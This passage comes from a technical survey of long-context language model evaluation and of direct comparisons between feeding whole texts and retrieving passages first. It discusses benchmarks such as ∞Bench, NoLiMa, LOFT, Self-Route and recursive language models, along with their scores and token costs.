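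The pattern also depends on the model. With 20 passages, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 did best when the relevant passage was near the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did best when it was near either end. Training can reduce the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B on generated questions whose answers depend on one or more segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of text. The fine-tuned model lost far less information in the middle. This fits the idea that ordinary training rarely teaches a model that important information can appear anywhere. A Transformer's attention can reach every earlier token equally well, so the design itself does not force a dip in the middle.

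A question with two gold passages adds another variable, the distance between them, so *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) extends the experiment to multi-hop questions. A model might find the first passage easily and still miss the second.

### How much text is needed, and how hard it is to find

Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, argue that the length of the input is a poor description of a task's difficulty. They propose two others. Scope is the smallest amount of information needed to solve the task. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find, and it rises when the information is

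- more obscured, for example by different wording
- more thinly spread among text that doesn't matter
- less often repeated elsewhere in the document.

They illustrate this with questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the city's estimated population has low scope and low dispersion, because the answer is in one short, easily found snippet. Counting the syllables in the article has high scope because it requires the whole text, but low dispersion because each syllable is easy to recognise. Asking whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy raises the dispersion, because the reader needs two snippets from different places. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage has high scope and high dispersion.

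Goldman and colleagues classify three of the five benchmarks. TriviaQA and WikiHop are missing from their list, but the same definitions apply to them.

| Benchmark | Scope | Dispersion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Low | Low | One paragraph of the page holds the answer |
| TriviaQA | Low | Low | One or two sentences are often enough, and the answer often occurs several times |
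| NarrativeQA | Low | Low in their list, but debatable | A few scenes settle most questions, often in words unlike the question's |
| HotpotQA | Low | High | The evidence is in two separate paragraphs |
| WikiHop | Low | High by design | The chain runs through up to three documents, though one is often enough |

NarrativeQA's placement in the low-dispersion group is hard to defend. Its scenes often imply an answer without stating it, as with the question about Oscar and Dana, and such obscured evidence counts as dispersion under the first criterion. Goldman and colleagues put QuALITY, another set of questions about long texts, in the high-dispersion group. They admit that their placements involve considerable subjective judgement.

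HotpotQA's placement is also generous because it assumes that a reader needs both paragraphs, which is true for perhaps a third of the development questions with the original distractors. But all five benchmarks clearly have low scope, whatever their exact dispersion, because none of their answers depends on most of a long text.

### Finding a passage and combining many

Padding a test with irrelevant text doesn't increase how much text a model needs to answer the question. A 100-token gold passage is less than 0.1% of a 128,000-token input, and a model that finds it and ignores everything else will score as well as one that has understood the whole input. A retriever paired with a short-input reader could do the same, which is the point of Goldman and colleagues' title, "Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?"

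The same is true of padded multi-hop questions, with one more passage to find. Putting 120,000 tokens of other text around the two gold paragraphs makes each one harder to find, but it doesn't make the model connect them, and many HotpotQA questions can be answered without doing so.

When many parts of a text contribute to one answer, a model has to combine them. One type of question in ∞Bench asks how much money a character spent on lunch in total over a whole novel. Suppose there are 20 lunches and the model finds each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It will answer a question about any single lunch correctly 95% of the time, but get the total right only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A model that does very well at finding planted facts can therefore fail most questions of this type.

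Goldman and colleagues found few tests with both high scope and high dispersion. In 2024 the tasks with the highest scope were artificial and easy to search, such as listing the most common words in the input, and the book summarisation datasets used texts of at most 20,000 tokens. They put two tasks from Long Range Arena, ListOps and the citation task, in the hardest group. But in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, models with only local attention did about as well on these tasks as any other kind, so high scope and dispersion don't guarantee that a test will separate good long-context models from weak ones.

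### What planted facts predict

In the most popular padded tests, called needle-in-a-haystack tests, the builder plants an unrelated fact in a long text and asks the model for it, rather than using benchmark questions. The version in ∞Bench hides a random five-digit pass key at one of 59 positions in about 122,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Developers like such tests because they are easy to make and work at any length.

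∞Bench also has harder tasks, including open and multiple-choice questions on English novels averaging more than 180,000 tokens. These are the results of four models of the time:

| Model | Pass key | Value for a random identifier | Novels, open questions | Novels, four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 89.0 | 22.2 | 67.3 |
| Kimi-Chat | 98.1 | 53.6 | 16.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude 2 | 97.8 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 62.9 |
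| YaRN-Mistral | 92.7 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 28.0 |

All four models found the pass key more than 90% of the time. But YaRN-Mistral never returned the right value for an identifier, and it barely beat guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Kimi-Chat did best on those questions, even though GPT-4 led on both lookup tasks. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, but *HELMET*, which compares task types, also finds that simple planted-fact tests predict performance on other tasks poorly. A test does little to distinguish between models when nearly all of them get close to full marks.

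Current models do far better than these four, and it isn't clear that the harder questions always need the whole novel. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks so that retrieving a limited number of passages would not be enough. But GPT-4o with DOS RAG correctly answered more than nine in ten of the multiple-choice questions after seeing only about a sixth of the average novel, though Zhang and colleagues may have meant a smaller selection than that.

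### Blocking memory and word matching

Padding the context doesn't prevent a model from answering from memory either. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1% of the questions right without being given any text, so more than half of them were poor tests of that model's reading.

∞Bench uses key entity replacement to make it harder to answer from a remembered plot summary. Annotators chose the prominent names in each novel, such as those of the main characters, and swapped them for unrelated ones in the text, questions and answers. This is a lighter version of the invented worlds of Gu and colleagues, since the events and most other details remain as the novelist wrote them.

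*100-LongBench* uses a filter instead. Yang and colleagues first ask a model each question without any text and discard the question if the answer scores above a threshold. One example asks which state's collapse gave rise to an ancient kingdom at war with Minyue in 135 BC. The model correctly named the Qin dynasty without the text. A filter leaves the text natural but, like MuSiQue's, goes out of date as newer models learn more.

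A model can also find a planted sentence by matching its words with those of the question. NoLiMa (2025) prevents this by using planted sentences that share almost no words with the question. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly with about 1,000 tokens of text and 69.7% with 32,000. This drop suggests that models do well on ordinary planted-fact tests partly by matching words. The brandade question in the 2026 study by Banerjee and colleagues, which adapts NoLiMa, uses the same approach. In Goldman and colleagues' terms, avoiding shared words raises dispersion but not scope, because one sentence is still enough to answer the question.

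### Separating length from general ability

A stronger model usually scores higher at every length, so a high score on a long input may say little about length. Yang and colleagues propose a measure called LongScore, which compares a model with itself on short inputs. They average the scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens to get a base ability B. For a score S at a longer length, LongScore is

LC = (S − B) / B

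They illustrate it with results from RULER, where the base is the score within 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Base | Average across lengths | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 96.5 | 88.2 | −8.6% |
| Yi, 34B | 93.3 | 86.3 | −7.5% |
| Phi-3 medium, 14B | 93.3 | 79.1 | −15.1% |
| LWM, 7B | 82.3 | 70.8 | −13.9% |

Llama ranks first and LWM last by average score, but Yi ranks above Llama and LWM above Phi-3 by LongScore. The LongScore ranking is more useful for comparing methods of extending a context window, because the methods may have started from models of different quality.

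Someone choosing a model to read contracts would want the first. LongScore can also favor a model that does poorly on short inputs. A model that scores 20 at every length gets a perfect 0%, which beats Llama's fall from 96.5 to 88.2, so LongScore has to be reported with the base score.

*100-LongBench* pads its tests with articles drawn at random from sources as different as legal contracts, financial reports and scientific papers, which makes the relevant article rather easy to pick out, perhaps by subject alone. HELMET's retrieved distractors are closer to what a search engine would return, and Liu and colleagues found that models did better with random distractors.

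LongScore also depends on the filter for remembered answers, because without it memory raises both the long and the short score. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3 with the gold passage alone and 53.8 when that passage was tenth of 20, a loss of 39%. But it scored 56.1 without any text, so with 20 passages it lost all 32.2 points that the gold passage had added.

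## Reading everything or retrieving first: the direct comparisons

Some language models can now take in a whole book as a single input, which raises the question of whether they still need a separate retriever. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists context windows of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 200,000 for Claude 3 Opus and two million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025, revised 2026) lists 272,000 for GPT-5 and one million for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all five.

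English Wikipedia is far too large for any of these context windows, so answering open-domain questions over all of it still requires a search. Systems can choose between reading everything and retrieving only when the text fits, as with one book, a set of reports or a few hundred passages. Reading everything then makes r, the chance that the evidence is in the input, equal to 1. Retrieval risks a lower r but gives the model less text to read, which may raise a, the accuracy when the evidence is there.

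### Five chunks or the whole document

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, compared retrieval with giving the model the whole text on nine sets of questions, including LongBench's versions of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and NarrativeQA and two sets about novels from ∞Bench. For retrieval, they cut each text into 300-word chunks and gave the model the five that Contriever rated most similar to the question. The HotpotQA and NarrativeQA scores are F1, and the average combines F1, accuracy and a word-overlap score for summaries.

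| Model | HotpotQA, whole text | HotpotQA, five chunks | NarrativeQA, whole text | NarrativeQA, five chunks | Average of nine, whole text | Average of nine, five chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.9 | 48.4 | 32.8 | 22.5 | 49.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 36.9 | 32.8 | 18.1 | 48.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.3 | 37.8 | 23.3 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 30.3 |

Models scored higher with the full input than with retrieval in nearly every comparison. The main exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo on the novels, which average over 140,000 words and far exceed its 16,000-token window. On the multiple-choice questions about the novels, it scored 43.7 with five retrieved chunks and 34.5 without retrieval.

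Five chunks are only about 1,500 words, and the gap between retrieval and reading the whole text shrinks as the number of chunks grows. On the seven LongBench sets, Gemini scored 37.9 with five chunks, 41.2 with ten and 44.1 with 50, against 45.5 with the whole text. But these texts are fairly short, and 50 chunks came to 95% of the full token count, so the retriever was leaving out very little. Li and colleagues left the chunks in order of similarity, and Laitenberger and colleagues later found that restoring the original order helps, so this comparison probably understates what simple retrieval can do.

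To see why retrieval failed, Li and colleagues had Gemini classify the questions it could not answer from the retrieved chunks. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, most of these questions needed the result of one step to search for the next. On NarrativeQA, most had answers that the story only implies.

Memory also contributed to these scores. Telling Gemini to answer only from the supplied text lowered its full-input score from 66.5 to 61.9 on HotpotQA and from 54.6 to 40.2 on MuSiQue. Li and colleagues used this instruction throughout. As a further check, they removed the 67 of 200 MuSiQue questions that Gemini could answer with no text. On the other 133, full input scored 31.8 and retrieval 15.5, a slightly wider gap than on all 200, so memory does not explain the advantage of full input.

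Artificial tests can favour either method depending on how the question is worded. On ∞Bench's hidden pass key task, Gemini scored 80.3% with retrieval and 65.3% with full input when the question asked for "the passkey". When the question asked instead for the special token hidden in the text, the full-input score rose slightly to 69.3%, but the retrieval score fell to 4.6% because the retriever depended on the word shared by the question and the text.

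### Reading everything only when the chunks fall short

The two methods gave identical answers to 63% of the questions, including some wrong answers. Li and colleagues therefore proposed Self-Route, which first gives the model the question and the five chunks and lets it reply "unanswerable". The model gets the whole text only if it gives that reply.

If the chunks make up a share c of the full text, and the model answers a share p of the questions from them, the number of tokens relative to always reading everything is roughly

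cost = c + (1 − p)

For Gemini on the LongBench sets, c was 0.17 and p was 0.82, which gives 0.35, while the measured figure was 0.39. Routing saves tokens only if p is larger than c, because every refused question uses tokens in both steps.

Over all nine datasets, Self-Route with GPT-4o scored 48.9, level with full input, using 61% of the tokens. With Gemini it used 38% of the tokens but scored 46.4, 3.3 points below full input. The difference comes from how readily each model declines to answer from the retrieved chunks. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o answered 52.5% of questions from the chunks and scored within 0.3 points of full input. Gemini answered 84.5% from the chunks and scored 6.7 points below full input, so it must have answered many questions from chunks that lacked the evidence. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) proposes a method that chooses between retrieval and full input before searching.

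### A small Wikipedia in every prompt

In a benchmark called LOFT, Lee and colleagues removed retrieval and gave the model an entire collection of passages with every question. For each dataset, they pooled the gold passages for up to 100 test questions and added random passages until the collection reached 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the HotpotQA collection has 1,222 passages. Each passage has a number before and after its text, and the prompt includes worked examples whose answers come from the same collection.

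The rival system used Gecko, a learned retriever, to pick 40 passages for Gemini 1.5 Pro to read. The table gives the percentage of answers at the 128,000-token size that contain a reference answer.

| Questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, everything | GPT-4o, everything | Claude 3 Opus, everything | Gemini, 40 passages | Gemini, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84 | 89 | 85 | 71 | 37 |
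| HotpotQA | 75 | 72 | 74 | 70 | 33 |
| MuSiQue | 55 | 47 | 45 | 45 | 10 |

With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the HotpotQA results are effectively tied. On two other sets, which ask for every item that fits a description, retrieval scored 7 and 11 points higher than Gemini with the full input, because Gecko is good at gathering many relevant passages.

Missed passages can't explain much of the HotpotQA gap. In a separate test, Gecko ranked both gold passages in its top two for 92% of the HotpotQA questions, so both systems nearly always had the passages they needed. The two-step retriever MDR did so for 66% when searching all of Wikipedia. LOFT is a much easier test than HotpotQA's full wiki setting because its random passages are easy for both retrievers and readers to rule out. Lee and colleagues attribute the full-input lead on multi-hop questions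 to step-by-step reasoning across passages, which ordinary retrieval pipelines usually lack but can add while keeping their retrievers.

Gemini used the text of the passages. When Lee and colleagues kept only the passage titles, its Natural Questions score fell from 84 to 39, close to its score with no text.

Full-input scores dropped at a million tokens, and at 128,000 tokens passages near the end of the collection were harder to use. Results also depend on the model. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.37 when it had to name the right HotpotQA passages in the 128,000-token collection, compared with 0.455 when a single search came first. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.90 on that task.

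### Accuracy that falls with length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer inputs reduce reading accuracy even without distractors, the usual explanation for the drop. They took problems from school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and programming that models solve well in short form, and split each into the evidence and the question. They then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

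Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, as well as it did with short inputs. Its accuracy on the problems still dropped by 24.2%. Du and colleagues then made the filler progressively weaker:

- Blank space instead of essays still lowered accuracy by at least 7 points for both open models tested, Llama and Mistral-7B, on every task.
- Blank space at the start of the input, with the evidence right before the question, still cost up to 20 points.
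- Blocking the model's attention to the filler left it with exactly the same visible text as in the short version, only further apart. Llama's exam accuracy fell from 62.8% to 41.7%.

The last experiment changes only the positions of the tokens. Du and colleagues, citing earlier work on position bias, suggest that a model may handle the distance badly because it rarely saw evidence and question so far apart in training. Two commercial models were affected less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and 1 on the exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on the mathematics problems and lost 4 on the exam questions. Du and colleagues also report that Claude lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, but its figures on two other tasks are identical to each other, so the Claude results may contain an error. None of these tasks involves long documents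 with real distractors.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from that copy alone, in a fresh prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a question answering task in RULER with 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. The model is in effect doing its own retrieval, so selecting evidence first still helps even with a million-token window. The method fails if the model copies the wrong text, and Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the open models because retrieval errors outweighed the gain.

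### Finding some of the facts, or all of them

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often a single search finds every fact a question needs. They used MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,255 answerable questions about 609 news articles totaling about 1.2 million tokens. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked them with OpenAI's larger embedding model. The top ten chunks held at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. For questions that require an inference across articles, the top ten held all the needed facts 8% of the time.

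They then had three models answer a sample of 50 questions and cite the lines that support each answer. The models got either the top chunks from the whole collection or every article with a needed fact plus 20 others. The second, long-context input averaged about 58,000 tokens.

| Input | All needed facts present | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 chunks | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
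| Top 50 chunks | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| Top 200 chunks | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Needed articles plus 20 others | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

The gap of 26 to 34 points at ten chunks partly reflects an easier task for the long-context models, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. The retriever had to search 609 articles, while the long-context models got a small set that was certain to contain the answer. Most models could not read all 609, so the long-context condition resembles reading the results of a perfect article search. The sample is also small, at 50 questions, so each question is worth two points and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

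The table also shows that GPT-5 often answered correctly without all the facts. With ten chunks, it got 60% of the questions right, though only 28% had all their facts. If it read complete evidence as well as it did in the articles, then 0.60 = 0.28 × 0.86 + 0.72 × g, where g is its accuracy on questions with missing facts, whether it used partial evidence, memory or guesses. This makes g about 0.50. With that value, the same formula predicts 82% for the 200-chunk condition, but GPT-5 scored 76%. The difference is three questions out of 50, which is weak evidence that disconnected chunks are harder to read than articles.

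Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test with three open models on 200 questions. With citations required, GLM-5.2 scored 52.5% with ten chunks, 74% with 200 and 88.5% with the articles. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between 200 chunks and the articles was two points, well within the margin of error.

Citations were poor in every condition. Given the articles, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered correctly and cited every needed line for only 28% of questions, and Sonnet 4.5 did so for 8%. Given just four chunks, the three models scored 34%, 26% and 26%, but these figures are inflated because the scoring ignores needed facts that the search missed. The four chunks contained all the needed facts for only 14% of questions.

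### The same eleven papers for both methods

The second test by Banerjee and colleagues gives both methods the same pool of text. Each question concerns one research paper on language processing, identified by an author's surname or by two or three words of its title. The pool holds that paper and ten others. The long-context model gets the whole pool, which has a median length of only 32,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens. The retriever picks three paragraphs from the pool and supplies them alone in one version, and with the titles and abstracts of their papers in another. GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

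On the 38 questions that the papers can answer, full input beat the better of the two retrieval versions for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 points. The decomposition suggests why. With full input, r is 1, so the score is a. If retrieval leaves a unchanged and a model gets nothing right without the evidence, which is plausible for details of individual papers, then r is the retrieval score divided by the full-input score. The table gives this ratio for the version with titles and abstracts.

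| Model | Eleven papers | Three paragraphs with titles and abstracts | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.474 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 | 0.82 |

All five models used the same retriever, so r should be the same for each, and four of the five values agree closely. If the retriever missed the evidence for about a fifth of the questions, that would explain the whole gap without any difference in reading. Consistent with this, Opus 4.6 wrongly called 13% of these questions unanswerable with full input and 24% with retrieval.

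Refusing to answer helps on the 12 questions that the papers cannot answer, and most models did better on these with retrieval. Over all 50 questions, GPT-5 scored higher with retrieval (0.55 against 0.48), while Opus 4.6 scored higher with full input (0.65 against 0.55). An average over both kinds of question can therefore hide retrieval's lower scores on the answerable ones.

Some of the missed evidence is easy to recover. A paragraph rarely names its own paper, so a search for "Smith et al." has little to match. Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before indexing a larger collection of about 281 papers, then searched it with 200 questions. The share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results rose from 43.5% to 61%, and GPT-5's score on answerable questions rose from 0.473 to 0.607. GPT-5 scored 0.757 when given the eleven papers in full.

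They attribute the remaining gap to the loss of surrounding text, but the search still missed some evidence for 39% of questions, which could explain the whole gap. If the trend for GPT-5 continued until the search found all the evidence, its score would be about 0.91, higher than with the full papers. That estimate is too high because the better index also found more of the partial evidence, but the data give no reason to think that GPT-5 reads selected paragraphs worse than whole papers.

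### Searching a long input with code

Newer systems mix the two methods. Zhang and colleagues keep the text out of the model's input and let the model explore it by writing programs. Their recursive language model works in four steps:

1. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only its length, its opening words and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code, for example a keyword search, and sees a shortened printout of the result.
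3. The code can also cut the text into pieces, send each piece with a question to another model, and save the replies.
4. The model repeats this until its code stores a final answer.

The test used 150 multi-hop questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Each question comes with 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, including all the documents needed to answer it. The system that used GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini handling the pieces, scored highest in the table.

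| System | Correct | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the whole text | 0%, because it does not fit | – |
| Agent that searches with BM25 | 51.0% | $0.71 |
| Repeated summarising | 70.5% | $0.57 |
| Code, without calls to another model | 88.0% | $0.44 |
| Recursive language model, two levels of calls | 92.0% | $0.55 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0% | – |

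The top two systems' scores differ by three questions. Most of the gain came from letting the model search the text with code, and the calls to other models added only four points. Zhang and colleagues observed that the model often used what it already knew to narrow the search. Similarly, real names helped models find evidence in the SynthWorlds experiments. A high score here therefore reflects memory as well as searching.

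The calls helped more when an answer depended on nearly every line. On OOLONG, which asks for totals over 131,000 tokens of labelled questions, GPT-5 scored 44.0 with the whole text in its input and 56.5 with two levels of calls. On a harder version that requires comparing pairs of lines in 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 without the calls and 65.5 with them, while the BM25 agent scored 24.7. Both texts fitted easily in GPT-5's input. Such questions need more than one pass through the text or a handful of retrieved passages.

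The method needs a model that writes reliable code. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, three levels of calls gave lower scores than no calls on two of the four tasks, partly because of syntax errors. Some runs become very expensive when the model struggles. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which compares such systems across five model families, found no best system, and equally accurate systems sometimes differed more than tenfold in cost.

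Other researchers are moving retrieval into the language model. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) has a small language model read 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, and output the number of the document that best answers the question. *UNREAL* (2026) uses a single model for both retrieval and long-context reading and tests it on collections of up to 100 million tokens.

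### Tokens per question

Reading the full input means processing many times more text per question than reading a short list of passages. These estimates are the number of passages times their average length, except for the articles, where Banerjee and colleagues report the total.

| Questions and model | Text in the input | Tokens per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA in LOFT, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 passages | 3,000 | 70% |
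| HotpotQA in LOFT, Gemini 1.5 Pro | All 1,222 passages | 90,000 | 75% |
| News questions, GPT-5 | 10 chunks | 2,600 | 60% |
| News questions, GPT-5 | 200 chunks | 51,000 | 76% |
| News questions, GPT-5 | Needed articles plus 20 others | 58,000 | 86% |

On HotpotQA, using 30 times as many tokens raised scores by at most five points. On the news questions, using 22 times as many raised them by 26 points, but the articles were guaranteed to contain the needed evidence, which no real search could ensure. Using 200 chunks takes nearly as many tokens as reading the articles, so a retriever that needs that many chunks to find everything no longer saves many tokens.

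At 2024 prices, one LOFT prompt of 128,000 tokens cost about $0.45 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, $0.64 with GPT-4o and $1.92 with Claude 3 Opus. Gemini took a median of 12 seconds for a prompt of that size and 100 seconds for a million tokens.

Caching can cut this cost when many questions share a text. If the question comes after the text, the provider can process the text once and reuse the result. A hundred HotpotQA questions would then require processing 90,000 tokens of passages instead of nine million. This order also worked better in LOFT, where putting the question first lowered Gemini's average score from 0.64 to 0.51.

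Caching doesn't eliminate the cost of a long context, because the model still has to refer back to it for every word it writes. *You don't need long context* (2026) estimates that later tokens can cost up to seven times as much as early ones on leading open models. It reports that models lost little or no accuracy when they frequently condensed their context. This result can't hold for every task, since repeated summarising scored 0.3 or less in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the pairs version of OOLONG, where almost any line may matter.

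### When a separate retriever still pays

The simplest reason to keep a retriever is the size of the collection. LOFT stops at a million tokens, but Lee and colleagues note that real applications may involve millions or even billions of documents. A retriever for long texts can also take little compute to train. Hu and Ji trained theirs in about two hours on a single graphics card, and it found the right facts more than 95% of the time in a synthetic three-step task with up to 10 million tokens. Unlike ordinary dense retrievers, it chooses each passage partly by its position relative to those already found.

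Changing facts are another, narrower reason to retrieve. Tang and colleagues point out that a model cannot answer from training about a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Either retrieval or full input can supply that text, but retrieval is easier to keep up to date. When one article changes, a retrieval system has to re-index only that article, while a cached prompt has to be processed again from the point of the change onward.

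Giving the model the full text is the better choice when the text fits in the context window, few people will ask about it, and the answer depends on several places or on something the text only implies. The user also doesn't have to guess how many passages to retrieve. Longer inputs can still lower accuracy, so even then it is worth trying to have the model copy out the evidence first, as Du and colleagues suggest.

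For collections too large to read in full, the news test suggests retrieving whole articles. The articles in its best condition averaged about 2,500 tokens each, so a retriever could return 20 of them in about as many tokens as 200 loose chunks. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary retriever would find the right articles often enough, because their test always included the needed articles.
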